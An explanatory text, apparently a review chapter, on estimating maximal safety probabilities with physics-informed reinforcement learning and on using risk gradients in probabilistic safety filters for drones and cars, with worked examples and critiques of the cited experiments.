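All the risk estimates so far are for a given policy. If the drone's controller reacts badly near the wall, the risk at 1 metre is high, and an engineer who relies on that figure will keep the drone far away, even if a better controller could fly there safely. *Physics-informed RL for Maximal Safety Probability Estimation* (Hoshino and Nakahira, 2024) therefore estimates the maximal safety probability, the chance of staying safe under the safest possible policy. This is harder because the risk depends on the policy, and finding the safest policy requires knowing the risk.

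### A maximum over actions

Write s(x, T) for the maximal safety probability with time T remaining. The one-step identity still holds, but the controller now picks the best action for the step:

s(x, T) = max over U of E[s(X_h, T − h)]

Expanding this for a short step, as for the risk equation, gives

∂s/∂T = max over U of { (f + gU)·∇s + ½ tr(σσᵀ∇²s) }

This is a Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, the standard equation of optimal control. The boundary conditions are the same as for a fixed policy.

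Suppose the controller in the running example can choose any drift speed between −1 and 1. The equation becomes

∂s/∂T = |s′| + ½s″

and the best action is full speed in the direction in which safety rises. With one wall, that direction is always away from it, so the answer is the familiar one for λ = 1. With a wall on each side, the controller should reverse direction halfway between them. The best action depends only on the sign of the gradient, so a rough estimate can be enough to find it. An estimate is most likely to get the sign wrong where the slope is close to zero, and there the choice matters least.

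Taking the maximum also biases the estimate upward. Suppose five actions all have a true safety probability of 0.90, and the estimates have independent errors of about 0.05. The highest of the five estimates averages 0.96, so a risk of 10% looks like 4%. Taking the maximum at every step can make the error grow.

### Turning a product into a sum

Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, but whether a trajectory stays safe is a product. If each safe step scores 1 and each unsafe step scores 0, the product of the scores is 1 when every step is safe and 0 otherwise.

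Hoshino and Nakahira explain that taking logarithms, the usual way to turn a product into a sum, fails here because the resulting terms depend on where the run began, while a reward may depend only on the current state and action. The logarithm of the safety probability has one term per step, which depends on the chance of surviving that step given survival so far. In the coarse version of the running example, the drone moves one metre at a time and goes towards the wall in 11.92% of cases. A drone that has survived two steps survives the third with probability 98.6% if it started 1 metre from the wall and 99.8% if it started 3 metres away.

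They solve this by adding a single number to the state, the time remaining:

1. The clock starts at the horizon and falls by one time step at every step of the run.
2. If the state leaves the safe set, the run freezes and its clock stops.
3. The reward is 1 at the last step before the clock runs out and 0 at all other steps.

A safe run collects a total reward of 1, while a failed run collects nothing because it never reaches the last step. The average total reward therefore equals the safety probability exactly, and standard reinforcement-learning algorithms can maximise it.

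The reward at the end also rules out a trivial answer. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues, 2026) uses TD learning without a clock to estimate the chance that a given policy reaches a target before it fails. The value is 1 at the target and 0 at failure, and elsewhere it is trained towards the value at the next state. Without a target, a value of zero everywhere satisfies this training rule perfectly. In a test on a simulated one-legged hopping robot with only the failures kept, the network classified every state as unsafe, including the 23.6% of test states from which the robot was at least 99% safe.

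### Q-learning with an added equation

Hoshino and Nakahira's 2024 algorithm, which they call physics-informed reinforcement learning, extends deep Q-learning. A neural network estimates Q, the chance of staying safe if the controller takes a particular action now and the best actions afterwards. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

- The data loss compares Q with the highest Q at the next observed state, or with the reward if the run has ended. This is ordinary TD learning.
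- The equation loss is the average squared residual at random points, which cover all remaining times up to the full horizon. It uses the action that currently has the highest Q.
- The boundary loss penalises wrong values at the failure boundary and at zero remaining time.

Only the data loss needs runs, and these can be shorter than the horizon. The equation links the change in safety over time to its slope and curvature in the state, so it can extend the estimate from short horizons to long ones. But the engineer has to know the drift and the noise, which Q-learning alone doesn't require.

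They tested the algorithm on a system with two state variables:

dX₁ = (−X₁³ − X₂) dt + 0.2 dW₁

dX₂ = (X₁ + X₂ + U) dt + 0.2 dW₂

The system is safe while X₂ stays between −1 and 1. The controller chooses U from five values between −1 and 1, and the horizon is 2. In eight repetitions, plain Q-learning often failed to find a safe policy, because its only signal was a single 0 or 1 per run. With the two extra losses, the algorithm found a safe policy, and safety rose faster early in training. The algorithm learned about as quickly as Q-learning with a hand-designed bonus for staying near the middle.

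They then shortened the training runs to 1.5 and to 1, but still estimated safety over a horizon of 2, which is at most twice the training horizon. Shorter runs made the estimates less accurate without the equation loss, but with it the estimates stayed close to Monte Carlo values at 100 test points, and fewer failures occurred during training.

Shorter runs have less time to fail, which explains some of the drop in failures. The runs also started all over the safe strip, right up to its edges, where failure is common. The experiment shows that a network can learn from fewer failures, but it doesn't test training on only safe runs. Too large a weight on the equation loss made training unstable, so Hoshino and Nakahira used 0.01 for full-length runs, 0.005 for runs of length 1.5 and 0.003 for runs of length 1. The equation therefore had the least weight for the shortest runs, which required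 the most extrapolation.

*Autonomous Drifting Based on Maximal Safety Probability Learning* (Hoshino, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied the algorithm to a car in the driving simulator CARLA, with 15 state variables plus time. The team required at least 60% throttle so that the car couldn't stay safe by not moving. In the first task, the car had to stay within a metre of the lane's centre for up to five seconds. The trained agents took the corner safely when they started near the centre, but their estimated safety probabilities differed from one agent to another. The team left checking the accuracy of these estimates to future work.

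In the second task, the car entered a corner sliding sideways at 30 metres per second. At the lowest of four learning rates, six of the eight training runs collapsed to zero reward. A few runs also collapsed at the best learning rate, and the team left these out of the plotted averages. The agent they selected drove through the corner in all 20 simulated runs they show.

However, they omitted the noise from the equation loss. Without noise, the equation describes a car that, from any state, is certain either to stay safe or to fail. This equation may still have helped the agent find a good policy, but it couldn't supply correct probabilities.

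### Six failures with a small residual

*Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (Hoshino and Nakahira, 2026) extends the method to the probability of reaching a target before entering a forbidden region. The state now freezes when it enters either set, while time continues, and the reward is 1 if the state is in the target when time runs out. Staying safe is a special case in which the target is the safe set, but being in it counts only when time runs out.

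The first test closely resembles the running example. The controller chooses a speed between −1 and 1, and the state moves at that speed with unit noise. It has 2 units of time to reach the point 2. The best policy is to always move forwards at full speed. Starting from 0, this succeeds 63% of the time, while moving backwards at full speed succeeds 1.1% of the time.

They compared three methods. TD3 is a standard actor-critic algorithm that learns from runs. It keeps two critics and uses the lower estimate to counteract the bias from taking a maximum. Policy iteration with PINNs, which comes from earlier work such as *Physics-Informed Neural Network Policy Iteration* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), trains a network on the equation for the current policy, switches to the actions with the best predicted values, and repeats. Their new method combines TD3 with the equation. They trained each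 method ten times from different random starts.

| Method | Runs with a good policy | Error in the estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 10 of 10 | Larger than in successful PINN runs |
| PINN policy iteration | 4 of 10 | Small in the 4 successful runs |
| Combined method | 10 of 10 | About as small as in those 4 |

The six failed PINN runs settled on nearly trivial functions that missed how the chance of success depends on the state. Yet their equation losses were no larger than those of the successful runs, and their boundary losses were similar, so an engineer who checked only these losses would have accepted all ten networks. The failures did show up in the TD loss, which is calculated from sampled runs of the system and was much larger for those six networks.

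The combined method avoids the problem by starting with TD learning and phasing the equation in. After k updates, the weight of the equation and boundary losses is

η(k) = 1/(1 + exp(−(k − 50,000)/10,000))

and the weight of the TD loss is 1 − η(k). The equation starts with a weight of 0.7%, reaches 50% after 50,000 updates and passes 99% after 100,000. Training continues to 200,000 updates, so in the second half the critics learn almost entirely from the equation, and they still don't collapse. This suggests that training on the equation can hold on to the right solution but often can't find it from a random start.

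### What a small residual proves

Any constant function satisfies the equation, and only the boundary values rule it out. *Mitigating Propagation Failures in Physics-informed Neural Networks using Retain-Resample-Release (R3) Sampling* (Daw, Bu and colleagues, 2022) argues that the correct values have to spread inwards from the boundary during training. If the interior settles on a trivial solution first, the trivial and correct solutions meet in a narrow band where the residual is very large but hardly affects the average. In tests on an equation that moves a pattern at a fixed speed, the network learned the solution when the speed was 10. When it was 50, the equation loss fell steadily but the error did not.

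Researchers disagree about the cause of such failures. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FP64 is All You Need*, blame 32-bit arithmetic, which makes a common training algorithm stop too early, and report that 64-bit arithmetic solves the problem. Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, found that 64-bit arithmetic isn't always enough. With it, a network can solve a wave equation using 10,201 training points, but theirs failed with 144. The residual was small at those points but large between them. Penalizing the residual's slope fixed this without adding points. Leiteritz and Pflüger (2021), in *How to Avoid Trivial Solutions in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, had also seen networks fall back to a constant when given few training points.

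Memorising a fixed set of points probably doesn't explain the six failures above, because Hoshino and Nakahira drew 1,000 new interior points at every update. However, they don't describe the sampling for the PINN runs separately.

When the policy is learned at the same time, the network can also learn the correct chance of success for a bad policy. In the one-dimensional test, a policy that always moves backwards has a true chance of success close to zero almost everywhere. A network that learned this chance exactly would have no residual for that policy and would match every boundary value. It would also be almost flat far from the target, so it would give the actor little indication of which way to move. This doesn't explain the six failures, however, because such a network would agree with the sampled runs and theirs did not.

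For a fixed policy, the largest boundary error and the largest residual together bound the network's error. A network that is badly wrong about its own policy must therefore have a large residual or boundary error somewhere, even if the averages are small. The 2026 paper's guarantee builds on PIPE's error bound, including its assumption that the network and its residual don't change too abruptly. A large residual in a narrow band makes that assumption harder to satisfy. Unless the learned policy is optimal, the guarantee rules out only large overestimates relative to the best possible policy.

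More state variables can make the average even less informative. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is L² Physics-Informed Loss Always Suitable for Training Physics-Informed Neural Network?*, study Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equations with a penalty on actions and no failure boundary. They prove that for some of these equations with at least eight state variables, a function can have the correct final values and an arbitrarily small squared residual, yet an arbitrarily large error. They recommend searching for the points with the largest residuals and training on those. The theorem doesn't cover the risk equation, but it shows that a low loss doesn't in general guarantee an accurate solution to this type of equation.

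It therefore makes sense to check both the average residual and its largest values at points that training didn't use. Comparing the network with simulated runs is a more independent test, but it requires many runs when failures are rare. Fontanari and colleagues used 4,000 runs from each test state just to decide whether the chance of success was above or below 99%, and they still couldn't classify up to 4.5% of the states.

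### Drifting in eight dimensions

The second test in the 2026 paper uses a simulated car that must enter a controlled slide without losing control on the way. Eight numbers describe the state: the car's position and heading relative to the road, its forward and sideways speed, its rate of turn, its steering angle, the road friction and the time remaining. The target is a small region around an unstable sliding motion, and the forbidden region includes states where the car has left the road or spun out.

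TD3 couldn't learn this task from starting states spread over the whole range, because most runs ended without reaching the target. Hoshino and Nakahira first started the car close to the target for a million updates, then widened the range and continued to five million before introducing the equation.

This step was fragile too. When they increased the weight of the equation too quickly, the policy got worse, and in some cases the critic became nearly trivial again. It also collapsed when every run started with the full time remaining, because the equation loss then covered many remaining times for which there was little data. It helped to start the runs with random amounts of time left, and to apply the equation mainly at states the car had visited, adding other states gradually. Unlike in the first test, they kept the TD loss at full weight throughout.

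OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent based on a language model, chose the weights for each further million updates. Its instructions were to keep the reward at least as high as TD3's and to reduce the gap between the network's estimates and Monte Carlo estimates. The Monte Carlo estimates come from counting successes in full simulations, so these simulations guided the training as well as tested the result.

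The table compares the final estimates with Monte Carlo values. The last column is the square root of the mean squared error.

| Method | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| TD3, full time remaining at the start | 0.0657 | 0.256 |
| TD3, random time remaining | 0.0636 | 0.252 |
| Combined method, 10 million updates | 0.0617 | 0.248 |
| Combined method, 15 million updates | 0.0586 | 0.242 |

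The equation reduced the mean squared error by 11% compared with the first version of TD3, but the typical error is still 24 percentage points. If the estimated chance of success is 50%, the true chance could easily be 30% or 70%. This can separate promising states from hopeless ones, but it is too inaccurate to measure a risk of one in a thousand. Hoshino and Nakahira also don't report TD3's accuracy after the same 15 million updates, so extra training may account for some of the improvement.

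The equation helped most where there was little data. The combined method was less accurate than TD3 close to the states that TD3 had visited, but more accurate further away. None of these papers measures the error in the gradient. A good policy is evidence that the gradient usually points in the right direction, but only weak evidence that its size is right.

### The remedy needs informative runs

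Starting with TD learning works only if the runs include enough successes and failures for the network to learn roughly what the solution looks like. Both outcomes were common in the one-dimensional test, but in the drifting test they became common enough only when the car started close to the target.

Rare failures are harder for TD learning. In the running example, a hundred runs from 3 metres usually contain no failure. Every run then collects a reward of 1, and the network learns that the drone is always safe. The TD loss and the residual are both zero for this answer, and only the condition at the wall contradicts it. TD learning would therefore lead the network to the kind of trivial solution it is supposed to prevent.

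Starting some runs near the wall would solve this. But even under the best policy, about 37% of runs fail when they start half a metre away, and with a real drone each failure is a crash.

Starting from an approximate solution might avoid these crashes. In the one-dimensional test, training on the equation kept the right solution once TD learning had found it, so an approximate solution from another source might also work. For example, an engineer could first train the network to match the exact formula for a simplified drone, then phase in the equation for the real one. Hoshino and Nakahira didn't test this in their experiments.

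## Using the risk gradient to keep a controller safe

An engineer who already has a useful controller may not want to replace it with the safest possible policy. Suppose the controller flies the drone up to a wall to take photographs and only needs correcting when the drone gets too close. A safety filter can check each action the controller proposes and, if the action is too dangerous, replace it with the nearest acceptable one. The risk gradient helps decide which actions are acceptable.

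### Why it isn't enough to limit the next instant

Many filters look only an instant ahead. They use a barrier function, such as the drone's distance from the wall, that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. A common rule for noisy systems lets the function's average fall no faster than η times its current value, where η is a constant the engineer chooses. With η = 1, the drone may fly towards the wall at up to 3 metres per second when it is 3 metres away, and 1 metre per second when it is 1 metre away.

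Without gusts, the drone would slow down as it approached the wall and never touch it. With the gusts of the running example, the drone can obey the rule throughout and still hit the wall. If it starts 3 metres away and always flies as fast as the rule allows, it hits the wall within 3 seconds in 83% of runs and within 5 seconds in 98%.

Limiting the probability of failure in each step has the same weakness, because small risks add up. If each step is 99.9% safe, 1,000 steps in a row are safe only 37% of the time.

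Simulating the whole future before each action avoids this problem but takes too long. Estimating the running example's risk at one state to within 10% takes 40 million simulation steps. A filter that compares five actions ten times a second would need 2 billion steps per second.

### Limiting how fast long-term safety may fall

In *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates*, Wang and colleagues calculate in advance the probability s(x, T) that a system starting in state x stays safe for a time T under a nominal controller, whose action in state x is N(x). While the system is running, the filter computes only how this long-term probability changes over the next instant.

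The same expansion that led to the risk equation gives the expected rate of change of s under an action U:

A(U) = (f + gU)·∇s + ½ tr(σσᵀ∇²s) − ∂s/∂T

The last term is there because the remaining time shrinks as the system runs. It drops out if the filter always looks the same time ahead. If the required safety probability is 1 − ε, an action is acceptable when

A(U) ≥ −η(s − (1 − ε))

Far above the required level, s may fall quickly. As it gets closer to the level, it must fall more slowly, and at the level it must not fall on average. Below the level, it must rise.

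To see why this works, let m be the average of s over all possible runs. Averaging both sides of the condition gives

dm/dt ≥ −η(m − (1 − ε))

The gap between m and the required level therefore shrinks no faster than exp(−ηt), so it never reaches zero. If s starts above 1 − ε and the action always satisfies the condition, the average of s stays above 1 − ε. Wang and colleagues prove this for a wider class of rules, in which an increasing concave function replaces multiplication by η.

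The action U appears only in the term gU·∇s, so the condition is linear in U, and the state gradient determines the coefficient of U. Standard software can find the nearest acceptable action quickly, even for a system with many motors. Wang and colleagues also propose a simpler version that adds a positive multiple of gᵀ∇s to the nominal action, which pushes the system toward greater safety.

When the end time is fixed, the condition becomes simpler still. Under the nominal controller, s satisfies the risk equation, so A(N) = 0. Subtracting this from A(U) leaves

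∇s·g(U − N) ≥ −η(s − (1 − ε))

The filter no longer needs the second derivatives of s, which are even harder to estimate than the gradient. In the running example, with 10,000 runs at each point and a step of 0.1, the noise in a finite-difference estimate of the second derivative is about 12 times the true value.

### What happens when the gradient has the wrong sign

Suppose the nominal controller pushes the drone away from the wall at 1 metre per second, as in the running example with λ = 1. The photography controller wants to fly towards the wall at the same speed. With no limit on the horizon, s is 1 − exp(−2x) and its gradient is 2exp(−2x). Set the required level to 99.75%, which is the drone's safety probability at 3 metres, and let η = 1. An action U, the speed away from the wall, is then acceptable if

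U ≥ 1.5 − 0.5·exp(2(x − 3))

| Distance | Risk under the nominal controller | Lowest acceptable U |
|---|---|---|
| 4 metres | 0.03% | −2.19 |
| 3.5 metres | 0.09% | 0.14 |
| 3 metres | 0.25% | 1 |
| 2.5 metres | 0.67% | 1.32 |

When the drone is 4 metres from the wall, the filter lets it follow the nominal controller towards the wall. The filter starts to slow the drone at about 3.8 metres and, without gusts, would stop it at 3.55 metres. If a gust carries the drone to 2.5 metres, the filter pushes it away faster than the nominal controller would.

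Suppose the filter knows the risk exactly but has to estimate the gradient. At 3 metres, the right side of the condition is zero, so only the sign of the gradient matters. If the estimate is positive, the drone must move away from the wall at 1 metre per second or more, but if it is negative, the inequality reverses and the filter allows any speed towards the wall.

The finite difference with a step of 0.1 and 10,000 runs at each point has noise equal to 71% of the gradient. Its sign is wrong in about 7% of cases, and in another 2% the estimate is exactly zero, so the filter accepts every action. In these 9% of cases the filter lets the drone fly towards the wall. Making a new estimate at every time step limits the effect of these errors, and the drone still moves away from the wall at an average of 0.82 metres per second. With a finite-difference step of 0.01, the estimate is negative or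 zero in 47% of cases, and the average speed falls to 0.06 metres per second.

Errors in an estimate made in advance don't average out like this, because the filter makes the same mistake every time the drone returns to a distance where the estimate is wrong. The estimates at neighbouring distances may still have the right sign, in which case the filter can correct the drone's motion there.

Below the required level, a wrong sign is more dangerous. Suppose that at 2.5 metres the estimated gradient has the wrong sign and a tenth of the true size. The filter then accepts only speeds of at least 2.16 metres per second towards the wall, so it drives the drone at it faster than the photography controller commanded.

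An error in the gradient's size matters too. At 3.5 metres, estimating the gradient at half its true value lowers the limit from 0.14 to −0.72, which lets the drone approach when it should be moving away.

### How accurate the estimates have to be

The theorem assumes that s and its derivatives are exact. Wang and colleagues remark that enough samples can make the estimation error as small as desired, but they don't work out how a given error affects the guarantee.

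For the simplified condition, the calculation is short. Suppose the estimate of s is never wrong by more than a, and the error in the gradient never changes ∇s·g(U − N) by more than b. An action that passes the test with the estimates then satisfies

∇s·g(U − N) ≥ −η(s − (1 − ε − a − b/η))

with the true values. This is the original condition with a lower required level, so the guaranteed safety falls from 1 − ε to 1 − ε − a − b/η. An engineer who knows a and b can compensate by asking for a higher level.

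PIPE's average errors in its own tests were 0.003 for the probability and 0.0006 for the gradient. Suppose these were the largest errors and U differed from N by at most 2, as in the drone example. With η = 1, a tolerated risk of 10% would become 10.4%, while one of 0.25% would become 0.67%. The Monte Carlo gradient in the same tests had an average error of 0.0278, which alone would add 5.6 percentage points to either risk. For rare failures, the absolute errors therefore have to be small compared with ε.

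### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee concerns the probability of staying safe from now on, averaged over runs. It doesn't limit the chance that the system has already failed.

The theorem also assumes that the action satisfies the condition at all times. No action can do this after the drone has hit the wall, because s and its gradient are then both zero. Some runs will always fail this way because the noise has no upper limit.

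If the drone in the example always takes the riskiest acceptable action, its chance of hitting the wall is about 0.015% in each second, which adds up to 0.15% over 10 seconds and 14% over 1,000 seconds. In general, since s can't exceed 1, s can fall by at most ηε per second on average under the condition. The chance of failing by time t is therefore at most the initial risk plus ηεt. The filter slows the accumulation of risk without stopping it, and a smaller η slows it further.

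The condition can also become impossible to satisfy before a failure occurs. A real drone may not have enough power to move away at the required speed. If s is the maximal safety probability, no action can raise s on average, because s already assumes the best possible control. Once a gust pushes s below 1 − ε, no action satisfies the condition, and the engineer has to specify a fallback, such as the safest available action.

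### Tests against other safe controllers

Wang and colleagues compare their filter with three others that account for only the next instant. One limits the average fall of a barrier function, as in the first example above. Another requires a similar limit to hold with 90% probability at each instant. The third uses the conditional value at risk, here the average barrier value over the worst 10% of outcomes after one step.

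The system has a single state variable that starts at 3 and is safe while it stays at 1 or above. The nominal controller pulls it towards 0, which is unsafe, and the noise is twice as strong as in the running example. The required safety probability is 90%, and each Monte Carlo estimate uses 10,000 trajectories.

In the first test, each filter always takes the riskiest action that its rule allows. The new filter keeps the average long-term safety probability close to 0.9, while the other filters fail to keep it high. In a second test, each filter intervenes only when the nominal action breaks its rule, and the new filter again keeps the largest share of runs safe.

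The next system has a trap at states of 1.5 or below, where the control action has no effect and the state drifts into the unsafe region. The other filters don't react to the trap because the state is still safe at 1.5, and their long-term safety probability falls to zero. The new filter keeps the probability at about 0.8 because the trap lowers s well before the state reaches it, but this is still below the required 0.9. One likely reason is that g is zero inside the trap, so no action there can satisfy the condition.

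These tests show why it helps to consider long-term safety, but they don't fully match the theorem, which requires s to start above 0.9. With the stated nominal controller and horizon of 10, the chance of staying safe when starting at 3 is below 1%. The reported values near 0.9 presumably refer to another policy or a shorter horizon. The paper's definitions also allow s to describe the system with the filter switched on.

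The tests also don't show how accurate the estimates have to be, because Wang and colleagues don't repeat them with fewer trajectories or a deliberately noisy gradient. With 10,000 trajectories and a safety probability of 0.9, a Monte Carlo estimate is typically off by 0.003, which is small compared with the tolerated risk of 0.1. In a further test with three state variables, all ten runs stayed safe, but that result is compatible with a risk of up to 26%.

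They also combine the filter with reinforcement learning. The agent proposes an action and the filter corrects it. The score is computed from the proposed action, so the usual policy-gradient formula still holds as long as the filter doesn't depend on the policy's parameters. They tested this on a system with states numbered 0 to 10. Higher states earn more reward, but states above 5 are unsafe. The agent learned to collect reward while the filter limited its visits to the unsafe states. However, the filter in this test corrects actions only when the state is already above 5, so an upward action and an upward disturbance can still take the system from 5 to 7.

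### Using PIPE's estimates in the controller

Wang and colleagues used PIPE in a filter of this kind on nearly the same one-dimensional problem, again starting at 3 with the boundary at 1. They simulated only 100 trajectories at each of about 400 training points, which covered states from 1 to 10 and horizons up to 10 at intervals of 0.5.

Estimates from so few trajectories can have a typical error of 0.05, so a slope calculated from two neighbouring points can have an error of up to 0.14. The safety probability can rise by at most 1 across the region's 9 units, which limits its average slope to 0.11, so the noise can easily reverse the sign of the estimated slope. PIPE's estimates stayed close to the Monte Carlo values but had a smoother gradient. Wang and colleagues conclude from the control runs that the filter can ensure long-term safety with PIPE's estimates. They plot the results but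 give no number for the share of runs that stayed safe.

The plots compare this filter with filters that look only an instant ahead. A more informative comparison would run this same filter with PIPE's gradient and with the raw Monte Carlo gradient. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the safety comes from the better gradient rather than from the filter's rule.

Failures in this test were also far from rare. Under the nominal controller, the chance of staying safe for 10 units of time is less than 3%, even when the system starts at 10. The test suggests that a network can turn noisy counts into a usable gradient, but it doesn't show whether a gradient learned from runs without failures would work.

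### Uncertain roads and spoken preferences

The filter described so far relies on known equations of motion. But the right action for a car on a winter road depends on how slippery the surface is, which may be unknown. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to such cases.

The car keeps a probability distribution over the unknown friction and updates it after each measurement. It calculates the long-term safety probability for each possible friction value and averages the results using this distribution. This average can change because the car moves or because the distribution is updated, and the condition limits the sum of the two changes. The state gradient again determines how the car's motion affects the average. Wang and colleagues prove that the average safety probability stays above the required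 level if it starts there and the condition always holds. But the calculated probability will be too high if the distribution wrongly favors a dry road.

The method was tested on a simulated car that has 12 state variables and must stay in its lane. The car uses model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short sequence of actions and carries out the first. The safety condition applies only to the next action, so the plan can be short. On icy roads, with 30 runs for each setting and a target of 90%, the method stayed above the target for every planning horizon. Two other controllers failed to keep the car in its lane when planning 2 seconds ahead and succeeded only at 4 seconds, which took more computation.

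A broader test covered 108 combinations of road conditions, initial beliefs, measurement noise and permitted distance from the centre of the lane. Wang and colleagues classified a combination as infeasible if the safety probability was below 0.3 with all three controllers. This excluded 71 combinations because their initial conditions were too demanding, which shows how restrictive the requirement of a safe start can be. In the remaining 37, the new method consistently reached the target at speeds comparable to those of the other two controllers.

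The method also takes instructions in ordinary language, such as "drive aggressively", which a language model converts into a safe set, an initial belief about the friction and a rule for updating that belief. The safety condition then uses that safe set, and the language model doesn't have to choose the car's actions. After each run, a language model can revise these settings using the driver's comments and the recorded data.

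In one test on icy roads, the driver first asked for an aggressive ride and then for a conservative one. The table shows the results with three language models.

| Language model | Change in average speed | Change in distance from lane centre | Time within 3 metres of the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −5% | −29% | 99%, then 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −18% | −57% | 99%, then 96% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | −16% | −51% | 100% in both |

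The car drove more slowly and closer to the centre, as the driver wanted, although with Gemini it spent more time outside the 3-metre limit. The safety figures are shares of driving time, so they don't show how many runs crossed the limit.

In another test, the driver insisted that an icy road was dry, so the language models started with a friction estimate between 0.82 and 0.90, when the true value was between 0.3 and 0.4. Most of the correction came from the measurements, which brought the estimate down to about 0.35 with all three models by the end of the first run. For the second run, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini lowered their starting estimates to just under 0.6, but DeepSeek still started at 0.84.
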